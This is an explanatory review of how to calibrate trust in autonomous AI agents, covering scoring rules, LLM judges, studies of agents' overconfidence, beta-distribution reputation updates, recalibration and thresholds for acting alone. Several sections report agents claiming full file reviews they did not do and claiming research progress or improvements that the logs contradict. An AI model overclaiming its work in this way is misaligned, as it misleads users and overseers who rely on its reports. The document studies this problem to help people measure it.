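# Outcome feedback and calibrated trust in autonomous AI agents

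## What does calibrated trust in an agent mean?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools, such as by searching a database, editing a file, sending a message or issuing a refund. Anyone considering giving an agent a task has to estimate how likely it is to succeed. That estimate helps them decide whether to let the agent work alone, have it work under review or not give it the task. Trust is calibrated when the estimate matches how often the agent succeeds. The idea comes from research on autopilots and industrial controllers, and one of the main ways of measuring it comes from weather forecasting.

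An AI agent that handles cancellations for an airline can look up a booking, apply the fare rules, cancel the flight and refund the passenger by itself, or it can stop and ask a member of staff to approve. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work using τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark in which agents issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. An episode is one attempt at one request, from the passenger's first message to the end.

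Suppose a passenger asks for a refund to her card, and the agent cancels the flight but issues a travel voucher instead. The outcome is a failure, whatever anyone thinks of it. A rating is a judgement of the episode, and it may still be favourable. The passenger may not notice the voucher and give five stars, or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade the agent's work) may read the polite transcript and pass it. The agent's stated confidence is the probability of success it reports, say 90%. The trust estimate is someone else's expectation of the agent's success. For example, the airline's operations manager might expect cancellations to go right 80% of the time. The trust can also be held by an organisation or another agent. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish trust held by an individual developer, by an organisation,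 and by another agent that takes the first one's output as its input.

In practice, one of these is often used in place of another. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes a method for estimating an agent's chance of success that uses an LLM judge's ratings as outcome labels. On a sample, the judge agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time. Even a check that inspects the outcome directly, such as comparing the airline's database with the state a correct cancellation would leave, can be wrong. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and is confident about it looks overconfident. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. Measured calibration was noticeably better on the smaller set.

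### Trust that matches capability

The standard account of calibrated trust comes from Lee and See's 2004 review in *Human Factors*, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a machine or a person. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See called distrust, leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) traces the idea of calibrated trust to human-factors studies of the 1980s, including Muir's.

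Lee and See also consider how finely trust tracks capability. Trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It has high functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system, and high temporal specificity when it follows moment-to-moment changes in capability. For example, an airline agent might almost always cancel single bookings correctly but mishandle group bookings when one traveller drops out. A manager who judges both tasks by the agent's average success rate will overtrust it on group bookings and undertrust it on single ones.

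People do seem to separate tasks in this way. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and rated it after each. They trusted it least to draft and send an email to a professor (3.10 on a five-point scale), and this was also the task where they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). Checking a final assignment before submission carried higher stakes, but the students could verify the result, and trust did not fall in the same way. I would not read the low trust score for the email task as a prediction that the agent would fail.

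The students objected to actions taken without a preview even when they rated the result a success, so the score reflects both their belief about the agent's competence and their dislike of irreversible steps.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Workload, perceived risk, time pressure and self-confidence all affect whether trust leads to reliance. Experiments often fail to separate the two. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the AI's advice. By that measure, a clerk who approves every cancellation an agent proposes because the queue is long would score as highly trusting. Defining trust narrowly as a probability estimate avoids this confusion and allows exact scoring.

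### Scoring a probability

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines a stated probability of success, *c*, as calibrated if Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p* for every value *p* that the forecaster uses, where the outcome *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For example, 80% of the cancellations given an 80% probability of success should succeed. Discrimination is a separate quality, which means giving higher probabilities to the episodes that succeed than to those that fail. Both apply to an agent's stated confidence and to a manager's trust estimate.

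The Brier score takes its name from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a US Weather Bureau paper. In its usual form for two outcomes, it is the mean of (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the forecast probability of success and *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks and reports 90% every time. Each success contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure contributes 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If it had reported 70% every time, the score would have been 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The difference, 0.04, is (0.9 − 0.7)². In general, for a constant forecast *c* and a success rate *q*, the score equals *q*(1 − *q*) + (*c* − *q*)². Only the second term depends on the forecast, and it is zero only when *c* = *q*.

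The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting the events' true probabilities, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score.

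Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. It is the average gap between confidence and success rate across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The agent that always reports 90% has an ECE of 0.20, and the one that always reports 70% has an ECE of zero. However, Lin and colleagues note that changing the number of bins, or switching from bins of equal width to bins with equal numbers of predictions, can change which method scores better.

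An ECE of zero is also easy to get. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) observes, a forecaster can push it towards zero by always predicting the overall success rate. The constant 70% does just that, and it is no help to a clerk who has time to check some of the cancellations and must choose which. AUROC exposes the defect. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, as in the formula in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026). Every pair is a tie under a constant forecast, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. (Rabanser and colleagues print the formula without the half credit, and on that version a constant forecast would score 0.)

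Suppose the agent still succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks, but now reports 90% confidence on 60 of them, of which 54 succeed, and 40% on the other 40, of which 16 succeed. It is calibrated and also discriminates. A clerk who checks the 40 doubtful cases will see 24 of the 30 failures, compared with about 12 if the 40 cases were picked at random.

Suppose asking a member of staff costs $10 and always prevents a mistake, while a wrong cancellation costs $50. Acting alone is then cheaper whenever the chance of success is above 80%. The last column of the table gives the cost of 100 tasks if the airline applies that rule to the reported numbers.

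| Reported confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | $1,500 |
| 70% on every task | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 | $1,000 |
| 90% on 60 tasks, 40% on 40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.79 | $700 |
| 100% on the same 60, 50% on the same 40 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.79 | $700 |

Correcting the overconfident constant saves $500, because the airline stops letting the agent act alone. Discrimination saves a further $300. In the bottom row, the agent has inflated every report by ten points, which doesn't change the ranking or, therefore, the AUROC. The inflation does no harm here because no report crosses the 80% line, but it would if the line were at 45%. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Lin and colleagues cite its classic decomposition into a calibration term, a resolution term that rewards separating easy cases from hard ones, and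 a term fixed by the base rate. For the third row, these come to 0 − 0.06 + 0.21 = 0.15.

All of this concerns whole episodes, and multiplying an agent's confidence in each step does not necessarily give a calibrated confidence for the episode. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin flip. In their example, a task has two steps that each succeed half the time, and the agent reports 50% for each. Both reports are calibrated, and their product is 25%. But if the same flip decides both steps, the task succeeds half the time when both need heads, and never when one needs heads and the other tails. An airline that wants to know how often cancellations go right therefore has to score the whole cancellation, not the database lookups along the way.

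### Scoring a judge

Different measures apply to a judge that passes or fails episodes. The true-pass rate is the share of real successes that the judge passes. The false-pass rate, which some papers call leniency, is the share of real failures that it passes. If a judge passes 63 of the airline agent's 70 successes and 12 of its 30 failures, the true-pass rate is 90%, the false-pass rate is 40%, and the agent's apparent success rate is 75% instead of 70%.

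Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. The judge above is right on 81 episodes in 100, but a judge that passed 75% of them at random would be right on 60, so kappa is (0.81 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.53. A judge that passes everything agrees with the outcomes 70% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

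The same rates apply to human reviewers. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, measures appropriate reliance by how often people accept correct output (the true-pass rate) and how often they catch incorrect output (one minus the false-pass rate).

### The feedback loop

An estimate of trust has to come from somewhere, and past episodes are the obvious place. The process runs in a loop:

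1. The agent acts, alone or with approval.
2. Someone observes the outcome, or a person or a judge rates the episode.
3. The operator records the result, along with the kind of task and the confidence that the agent reported.
4. The operator, or the agent itself, updates the estimate for that kind of task, by whatever rule.
5. The operator decides how much to delegate next time, and the agent acts again.

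The last step affects the second. Lee and See described the effect for industrial automation: people do not use a system they distrust, so they see little of what it can do and their trust has no chance to grow. Operators may monitor a highly trusted system less often, and their trust can keep rising despite occasional faults. Small differences in initial trust can therefore lead one operator to hand everything over and another to do everything by hand.

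In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built this dependence into a test of how language models trust a partner. In each of 324 scenarios, a model decides three times in a row whether to delegate to an imperfect partner, verify its work, assist it or take over. In one scenario, delegating a job reveals whether the partner succeeded, while using a paid backup guarantees the job gets done but reveals nothing about the partner. Because the rules and costs are explicit, Chu and Huang could compute the lowest-cost action at every point, including the value of the information each action would provide. GPT-5.6 Sol chose optimally at all three stages in 314 scenarios (97%). The other six models did so in 57% to 82% of scenarios.

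The models often made mistakes even when they noticed the evidence. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 changed course in all 36 paired histories where they should have, and held steady where they should have, but they sometimes bought too much protection. After a partner's success, they moved to a stricter contract when the basic one was enough, and after a failure, they paid for a full guarantee when the stricter contract would have been enough. Models also paid for information they could not use. In one group of scenarios, 61 of 108 unnecessary tests could not have lowered later costs even if the tests had been free. Supplying the exact probabilities removed some errors and introduced others. Real operators have a harder problem than these models did, because nobody gives them the partner's rules or a price list, and they must first estimate the probability accurately from whatever record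 they have.

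## How well do agents predict their own success?

An operator with no record of past episodes can still ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. In the best-documented test, on coding tasks in early 2026, the agents' estimates were far too high and barely distinguished successes from failures. Some later models overestimate their chances less, and a few now underestimate them.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

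In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change real software projects and tests determine whether they succeeded. A typical solution changes about 100 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The estimates are self-assessments in that the same model did both jobs, but the estimating agent had no memory of doing the work.

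That agent had different information depending on when it gave its estimate. Before the work, it had the task description and could read the code but not change or run it. During the work, it read the record so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the set of code changes) without running the tests. In a second version of this final review, it was instructed to look for bugs before giving a number.

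| Estimate | GPT mean | Gemini mean | Claude mean | GPT AUROC | Gemini AUROC | Claude AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| At 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| *Actual success rate* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* | | | |

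After an ordinary review, the estimates exceeded the success rates by 34 to 55 percentage points. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro may have caused some successes to be recorded as failures, which would exaggerate the gap. Kaddour and colleagues note that Barkan, Black and Sourbut, working at the same time, also found overconfidence on coding tasks.

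A constant forecast equal to each model's success rate would have had a Brier score of about 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, where lower is better. The models' own estimates, made before or after the work or combined, scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 at best. By this measure, a single success rate calculated from recorded outcomes would have been a better forecast than the models' estimates for individual tasks.

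Asking three models didn't help much either. When each estimated its chances before starting, all three made the same prediction (above or below 50%) on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Why seeing the patch may hurt

All three models were slightly worse at separating successes from failures when they reviewed the finished patch than when they saw only the task description, even though the patch gave them more information. The differences are small and the uncertainty is large. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 afterwards (0.46 to 0.70). Claude's fell from 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) to 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67). All four intervals include 0.5, the AUROC expected from guessing. Kaddour and colleagues call the consistent direction suggestive, but if each model were equally likely to get better or worse, all three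 would change in the same direction one time in four.

Their explanation is that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer. Without a patch, the agent has to think about what makes the task hard, but once it has one, it can check whether the code looks sensible, and failed patches often do. One task involved adding a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on an exact internal name that would be hard to find without outside documentation. The reviewer, after seeing the patch, described the logic as sound and gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

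Estimates made during the work did not clearly separate failing runs from successful ones, which an operator would need in order to stop failing runs early. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but the average estimates for successes and failures stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The drop was slightly larger on successful runs (46 points, against 38 on failures), so an operator who stopped runs whenever Claude's confidence collapsed would have stopped successful ones too. Gemini is a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but this is based on only 22 successes.

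The falling estimates improved calibration, more or less by accident. Three-quarters of the way through, GPT's ECE was 0.19, lower than after either review of the finished patch, because its average estimate had fallen towards 35%.

### Asking for bugs

In adversarial review, Kaddour and colleagues ask the reviewer what is wrong with a patch rather than whether it is correct. This can reveal real defects. In one task, a patch was supposed to make a search identifier available in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a small, tidy addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Adversarial review raised the cost per review from $0.23 to $0.52.

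Overall, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The reviewer might be getting better at spotting bad patches, or it might be lowering all its estimates, which helps any forecaster whose estimates are too high. To find out which, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on successful and failed patches.

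GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on the successes and 12 on the failures, so the adversarial prompt made the model more pessimistic but no better at telling the two apart. Recorded outcomes can correct the overall level of the estimates more easily. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated probabilities into observed success rates. Applying it to GPT's ordinary reviews reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the adversarial prompt, but it keeps the estimates in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58.

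For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failures than on successes (18 points against 5 for Gemini, and 16 against 8 for Claude). A real gain in discrimination would produce this pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

Models may also be overconfident because they favour their own work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on a sample of 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches. Both reviewers rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT succeeded more often on the full set of tasks, so a difference in quality could account for much of this pattern. Both models were overconfident about the other's patches as well as their own.

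### Confident claims in longer projects

Coding tasks in this experiment took up to about 15 minutes each, but research projects can run for a day, and an agent that misjudges its progress early can waste the rest of the time. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents the code and baseline methods from five published machine-learning papers, withheld each paper's own method, and asked the agents to beat the baselines. An agent running on GPT-5 did so in 1 of 15 runs.

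In an additional run, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a hint about the withheld method, which was to train a generator of synthetic experience for a reinforcement-learning system. The generator never produced any data. The agent wrote that returns "should improve substantially" when they were near zero. Later it wrote that its pipeline was in a "strong state" when its average return was about 17, against 3,395 for the baseline. The researchers observe that the agent made these statements after a code change or the launch of a job, without first running basic checks.

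Contrary evidence didn't always correct an agent's expectations. In another run, by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, the training crashed and its log stopped updating at 12:57 pm. The agent checked the file at least six times over the next eight hours or so and noted that the timestamp was stuck, but it attributed this to delayed writing and kept waiting.

These examples were picked from transcripts and have no probabilities attached, so they can't show how often such misjudgements happen. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) counts some by comparing agents' verdicts on their own experiments with the logged results. On a model-training "speedrun", agents claimed improvements several times more often than they made them, partly because rerunning the same configuration changed the result more than most of their modifications did. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) built on an improvement that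 wasn't real.

Agents can also misreport whether they did the work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked coding agents to review every file in a set. The agents missed some files in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs the final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything. Like an overconfident probability estimate, a false claim of full review leads users who rely on the final report to trust the agent too much.

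### Has the gap narrowed?

Overconfidence has shrunk in some newer models, though perhaps because their work improved and not because they judge it better. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) includes a preliminary study in which agents rebuilt programs from compiled versions and documentation, then scored their own work from 0 to 100. The true score was the share of hidden tests the rebuilt program passed, so the agents were estimating the quality of their work, not their probability of success. Claude Opus 4.8 passed about 65% of the tests on average and GPT-5.5 about 61%, and both overrated themselves by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82% but still overrated itself, giving scores in the mid-90s to several runs that passed fewer than half the tests.

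Claude Opus 5 averaged 97% and usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. Together, the Claude figures suggest that the models kept rating themselves at roughly 85% while the quality of their work rose above that. The comparison is loose because the wording and timing of the question changed between the two rounds, but one hard case supports it. On the source code of the programming language PHP, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed around 70%, and their true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

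A similar pattern appears when a newer model reviews other models' work. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol read finished runs by three other models and estimated the probability that each had succeeded. Its ECE was 0.20 on a set of coding tasks with a 73% success rate, 0.46 on a set with a 49% success rate, and 0.58 on business workflows with a 39% success rate. A reviewer that answered 95% every time would have scored almost the same, with ECEs of 0.22, 0.46 and 0.56. GPT-5.6 Sol's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57, where 0.50 is chance. Difficulty may also help explain why Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.37 when it reviewed patches but 0.14 on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a calibration test outside agent work on which its answers were correct about 75% of the time.

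King and colleagues improved on the direct question without using any outcome data. Their method has the model break "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, rate each one against evidence from the run, and multiply the ratings. On the business workflows, this cut Sol's ECE from 0.58 to 0.24 and raised its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.67. Multiplying ratings below one lowers the result, so some of the calibration gain comes from the same general lowering of estimates that adversarial review produced in GPT, but a uniform reduction can't explain the higher AUROC.

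Tests still find that agents are overconfident about their own success. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read the description of a command-line task and estimated their chance of success before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

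In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents built models to forecast simulated financial returns and stated the probability that these models would beat a simple benchmark on later data. When the agents concluded that returns were predictable, their average stated probability exceeded their success rate by 18 to 31 percentage points. Agents running on Opus gave an average probability of 59% and beat the benchmark 41% of the time, compared with 69% and 48% for Sol, and 66% and 35% for Terra. The stated probability added almost no information beyond the agent's yes-or-no answer on whether returns were predictable.

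The evidence on discrimination is more mixed. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.83 for confidence that four models stated after finishing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark. These are well above anything Kaddour and colleagues found, and they count against the idea that looking at finished work generally ruins a model's judgement. King and colleagues kept only harder problems from the same benchmark and found AUROCs of 0.57 with Sol and 0.66 with Qwen-3.8 27B for a direct question. Part of the difference may therefore be that easy tasks are easy to recognise. On AppWorld, a benchmark where failed runs tend to look clean, the four models in *Confidence Comes from Experience* averaged an AUROC of 0.72.

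The newest models do not all err in the same direction. In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed small research experiments and forecast specified results, which is a different task from predicting their own success. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gave probabilities that were too high, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. The agents beat a base-rate forecast, with a Brier score of 0.192 against 0.240, but they did not measurably beat a model that had read only the original paper and the registered plans. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every agent's stated confidence would improve some of these models' forecasts and make others worse.

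## How does a record of outcomes change the trust placed in an agent?

No fixed correction suits every agent, so an operator who wants an accurate estimate has to learn from a particular agent's results on a particular kind of task. Most of the arithmetic predates language models, but it only works if the operator recorded the right information at the time.

### What to write down

Suppose the airline agent cancels a booking, refunds the passenger's card and reports 90% confidence. A useful record of this includes the kind of task, the model version, the stated confidence, the action taken, the outcome, and who or what determined the outcome. The operator needs the stated confidence to check how often 90% claims come true, and the model version to separate results from before and after an upgrade. The action matters because a wrong refund costs more than a wrong fare lookup. The operator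 also needs to know who or what determined the outcome, because a database comparison, a passenger's rating and a clerk's approval go wrong in different ways. A clerk, for example, may approve out of habit.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a similar record for online marketplaces where agents bid for software work. Each entry lists the agent, the task, the outcome, the time, the verification method and any later dispute or penalty. It also ranks the verification method by strength, with inspecting code without running it below running tests, and running tests below having an expert try to break the code. The entry has no separate field for the model version or the agent's stated confidence, so it would help an operator compare agents but not correct an agent's overconfidence.

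### From a claim to an estimate

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) turns records of outcomes into estimates of the chance of success, *p*, for online trading sites like eBay. It describes what the operator believes about *p* with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Each success adds one to α and each failure adds one to β. The starting distribution is Beta(1,1), which is flat, so seven successes and one failure give Beta(8,2), with a mean of 0.8.

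The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. The starting curve is proportional to *p*^(α−1) × (1 − *p*)^(β−1), and the probability of *k* successes in *n* attempts is proportional to *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*). Multiplying them adds the exponents, which gives Beta(α + *k*, β + *n* − *k*).

An operator can start from the agent's own claim instead of a flat curve. If the agent claims to get 90% of cancellations right, the operator can count that as ten past results, nine of them successes, and start from Beta(9,1). If the agent then succeeds on 26 of 40 cancellations, the result is Beta(35,15), with a mean of 0.70 and a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.82. The mean is a weighted average of the claim and the record: 10/50 × 0.90 + 40/50 × 0.65. If the operator had given the claim the weight of 100 results, the estimate would still be 0.83, and with a weight of two it would be 0.66. A small weight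 seems wise, given how far the coding agents tested by Kaddour and colleagues overestimated themselves.

At the same success rate, a longer record gives a narrower interval. With a uniform prior, 7 successes in 10 give an interval of about 0.39 to 0.89, while 70 in 100 give about 0.60 to 0.78.

All of this assumes that the chance of success stays the same and that the results are independent. If one fault in the fare system makes 20 cancellations fail in an afternoon, the operator has learned about one fault, but the rule counts 20 failures. Jøsang and Ismail let several observers pool their evidence by adding up their counts, and they too require independence, so that nobody counts the same evidence twice. They also allow partial results, so a transaction that went half right can add 0.5 to the successes and 0.5 to the failures.

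### When old results go stale

A success rate can change when a developer replaces the model or the airline rewrites its fare rules. Jøsang and Ismail handle this with a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the earlier counts each time a new result arrives. With a factor *r*, a result from *n* steps ago is weighted by *r*^*n*. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives an example with a factor of 0.5. After five successes, starting from a uniform prior, the ordinary estimate is 0.86 and the discounted one is 0.75. A single failure then lowers the ordinary estimate to 0.75 and the discounted one to just under 0.50.

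Discounting older results lets the operator respond quickly, but it also means the operator can never become very certain. The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − *r*), so with a factor of 0.9 even a record of thousands of cancellations counts for no more than ten. (ElSalamouny and colleagues put this at eight, but their formula gives ten.) The operator also has to discount the agent's original claim. Otherwise the ten imaginary results in Beta(9,1) keep half the weight forever, and the estimate for an agent that succeeds 65% of the time hovers around 0.78.

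Choosing the discount factor is mostly guesswork. ElSalamouny and colleagues cite a suggestion of *r* = 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of results over which behaviour stays steady, but they note that it includes no way to estimate *m*. If behaviour never changes, discounting old results throws away good evidence.

With AI agents, the operator often knows exactly when the change happened, which is a good reason to record the model version. On the day of an upgrade, the airline could shrink Beta(35,15) to Beta(7,3), which has the same mean but the weight of only ten results. If the new version gets 18 of its first 20 cancellations right, the estimate rises to 0.83. If the airline kept the old record at full weight, the estimate would be 0.76, and if it dropped the old record, the estimate would be 0.90, based on just 20 results. Gradual discounting remains useful for unannounced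 changes.

### Borrowing from other tasks

A new kind of task starts with no record of its own. Suppose an agent has succeeded on 70% of cancellations overall but on only two of its first six cancellations of group bookings. Applying the overall rate to group bookings ignores those six results, while relying on them alone gives an estimate of 33% from very little evidence.

Chishti and colleagues give each agent a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. In their invented example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate. Another has completed only 50, but it has also done 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate confirmed by expert reviewers. A marketplace choosing an agent for a security audit would favour the second based on the cards, but probably the first based on a single overall score. The drawback is that every agent starts each new kind of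 work with an empty card.

Partial pooling is a compromise in which the operator starts from the overall rate but gives it limited weight. With a weight of ten results, group bookings start at Beta(7,3), and two successes in six attempts move them to Beta(9,7), with a mean of 0.56. After 20 successes in 60 attempts, the estimate would be 0.39, because the group bookings' own record would far outweigh the overall rate.

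The right weight depends on how much success rates vary between kinds of task. A weight of ten here amounts to assuming a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points between them. If the true rates cluster in this way, partial pooling reduces the average error across kinds of task, but it doesn't guarantee a better estimate for any one of them. For example, if the agent's true success rate on group bookings is 33%, pooling makes the operator overtrust it there until enough failures have accumulated.

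### Correcting stated confidence

A beta estimate gives every cancellation of the same kind the same probability of success. If the agent also states its confidence in each cancellation, the operator can use the record to build a recalibration map, which converts each stated confidence into the success rate observed at that level.

Platt scaling, which Kaddour and colleagues applied to GPT's reviews, fits the curve 1/(1 + e^−(*ax* + *b*)), where *x* can be the log-odds of the stated confidence. The operator estimates only two numbers, *a* and *b*, so a modest record is enough, but the true relationship must roughly follow the curve. Isotonic regression allows any relationship in which the success rate never falls as stated confidence rises. Suppose the 40 cancellations split evenly between stated confidences of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, with 4, 7, 6 and 9 successes out of ten. The 80% group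 did worse than the 70% group, so isotonic regression merges the two. It then maps 60% to 40%, both 70% and 80% to 65%, and 90% to 90%. With so few results at each level, some of these steps will be noise.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression can each make an agent's confidence match its past success rates. The match carries over to new episodes only if they resemble the old ones, so a correction fitted to single bookings may fail on group bookings. Isotonic regression can create ties, but neither method reverses the order in which the agent ranks episodes by confidence, so both do little to improve discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures.

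Sharma, Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench*, used isotonic maps to decide whether an agent's proposed action should go ahead. They fitted a separate map for each agent and field, using scores from an LLM judge rather than outcomes, so the maps predict the judge's opinion from the agent's confidence. In tests on medical, financial and factual questions, the mapped confidence alone reduced harmful actions only marginally. Adding checks for things such as citations and out-of-date information cut them to about 10–13% of the original number. The experiment doesn't show how well maps fitted to verified outcomes would have worked.

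### Deciding when the agent should act alone

Let *g* be the gain if the agent acts alone and succeeds, *l* the loss if it acts alone and fails, and zero the value of not letting it act alone. The expected value of acting is *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. This is positive when *p*(*g* + *l*) > *l*, so the agent should act alone if

*p* > *l*/(*g* + *l*).

In the airline example, *g* is the $10 saved by not asking a member of staff and *l* is $40 (the $50 cost of a mistake minus the $10 saved), which gives the same 80% threshold as before. The agent's own claim of 90% would justify acting alone, because it would gain $5 on average. At the updated estimate of 70%, acting alone loses $5 on average.

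Only the mean of the beta distribution matters for a single decision, because the expected value is linear in *p*. The width of the interval also matters when the operator will face the same decision many times. An agent with an estimate of 70% from five results might be much better than that, so a few more trials could be worthwhile, whereas more trials after 500 results would reveal little.

The rule depends on an accurate *p*. Another approach is to leave the agent's stated probabilities as they are and move the threshold as results come in. The method comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, and they designed it for prediction sets. These are ranges of values that should contain the right answer a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. The method keeps a working error level, α*ₜ*, and updates it after each prediction:

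α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*).

Here α is the target error rate (not the α in the beta distribution), err*ₜ* is 1 if the set missed the answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss makes the next set wider, and a hit makes it slightly narrower. A larger γ makes the sets adjust faster but vary more in size.

Gibbs and Candès prove that over *T* predictions, the share of misses differs from the target by at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(*T*γ), where α₁ is the starting error level and γ is the step size, whatever process generates the data. With their step size of 0.005 and target of 10%, the bound is 181/*T* if α₁ is also 10%. That is under two percentage points after 10,000 predictions, but after 100 it is greater than 1 and so rules nothing out. When they tried the method on stock-market volatility, coverage stayed close to 90% over two-year windows. A version with a fixed error level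 failed badly on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

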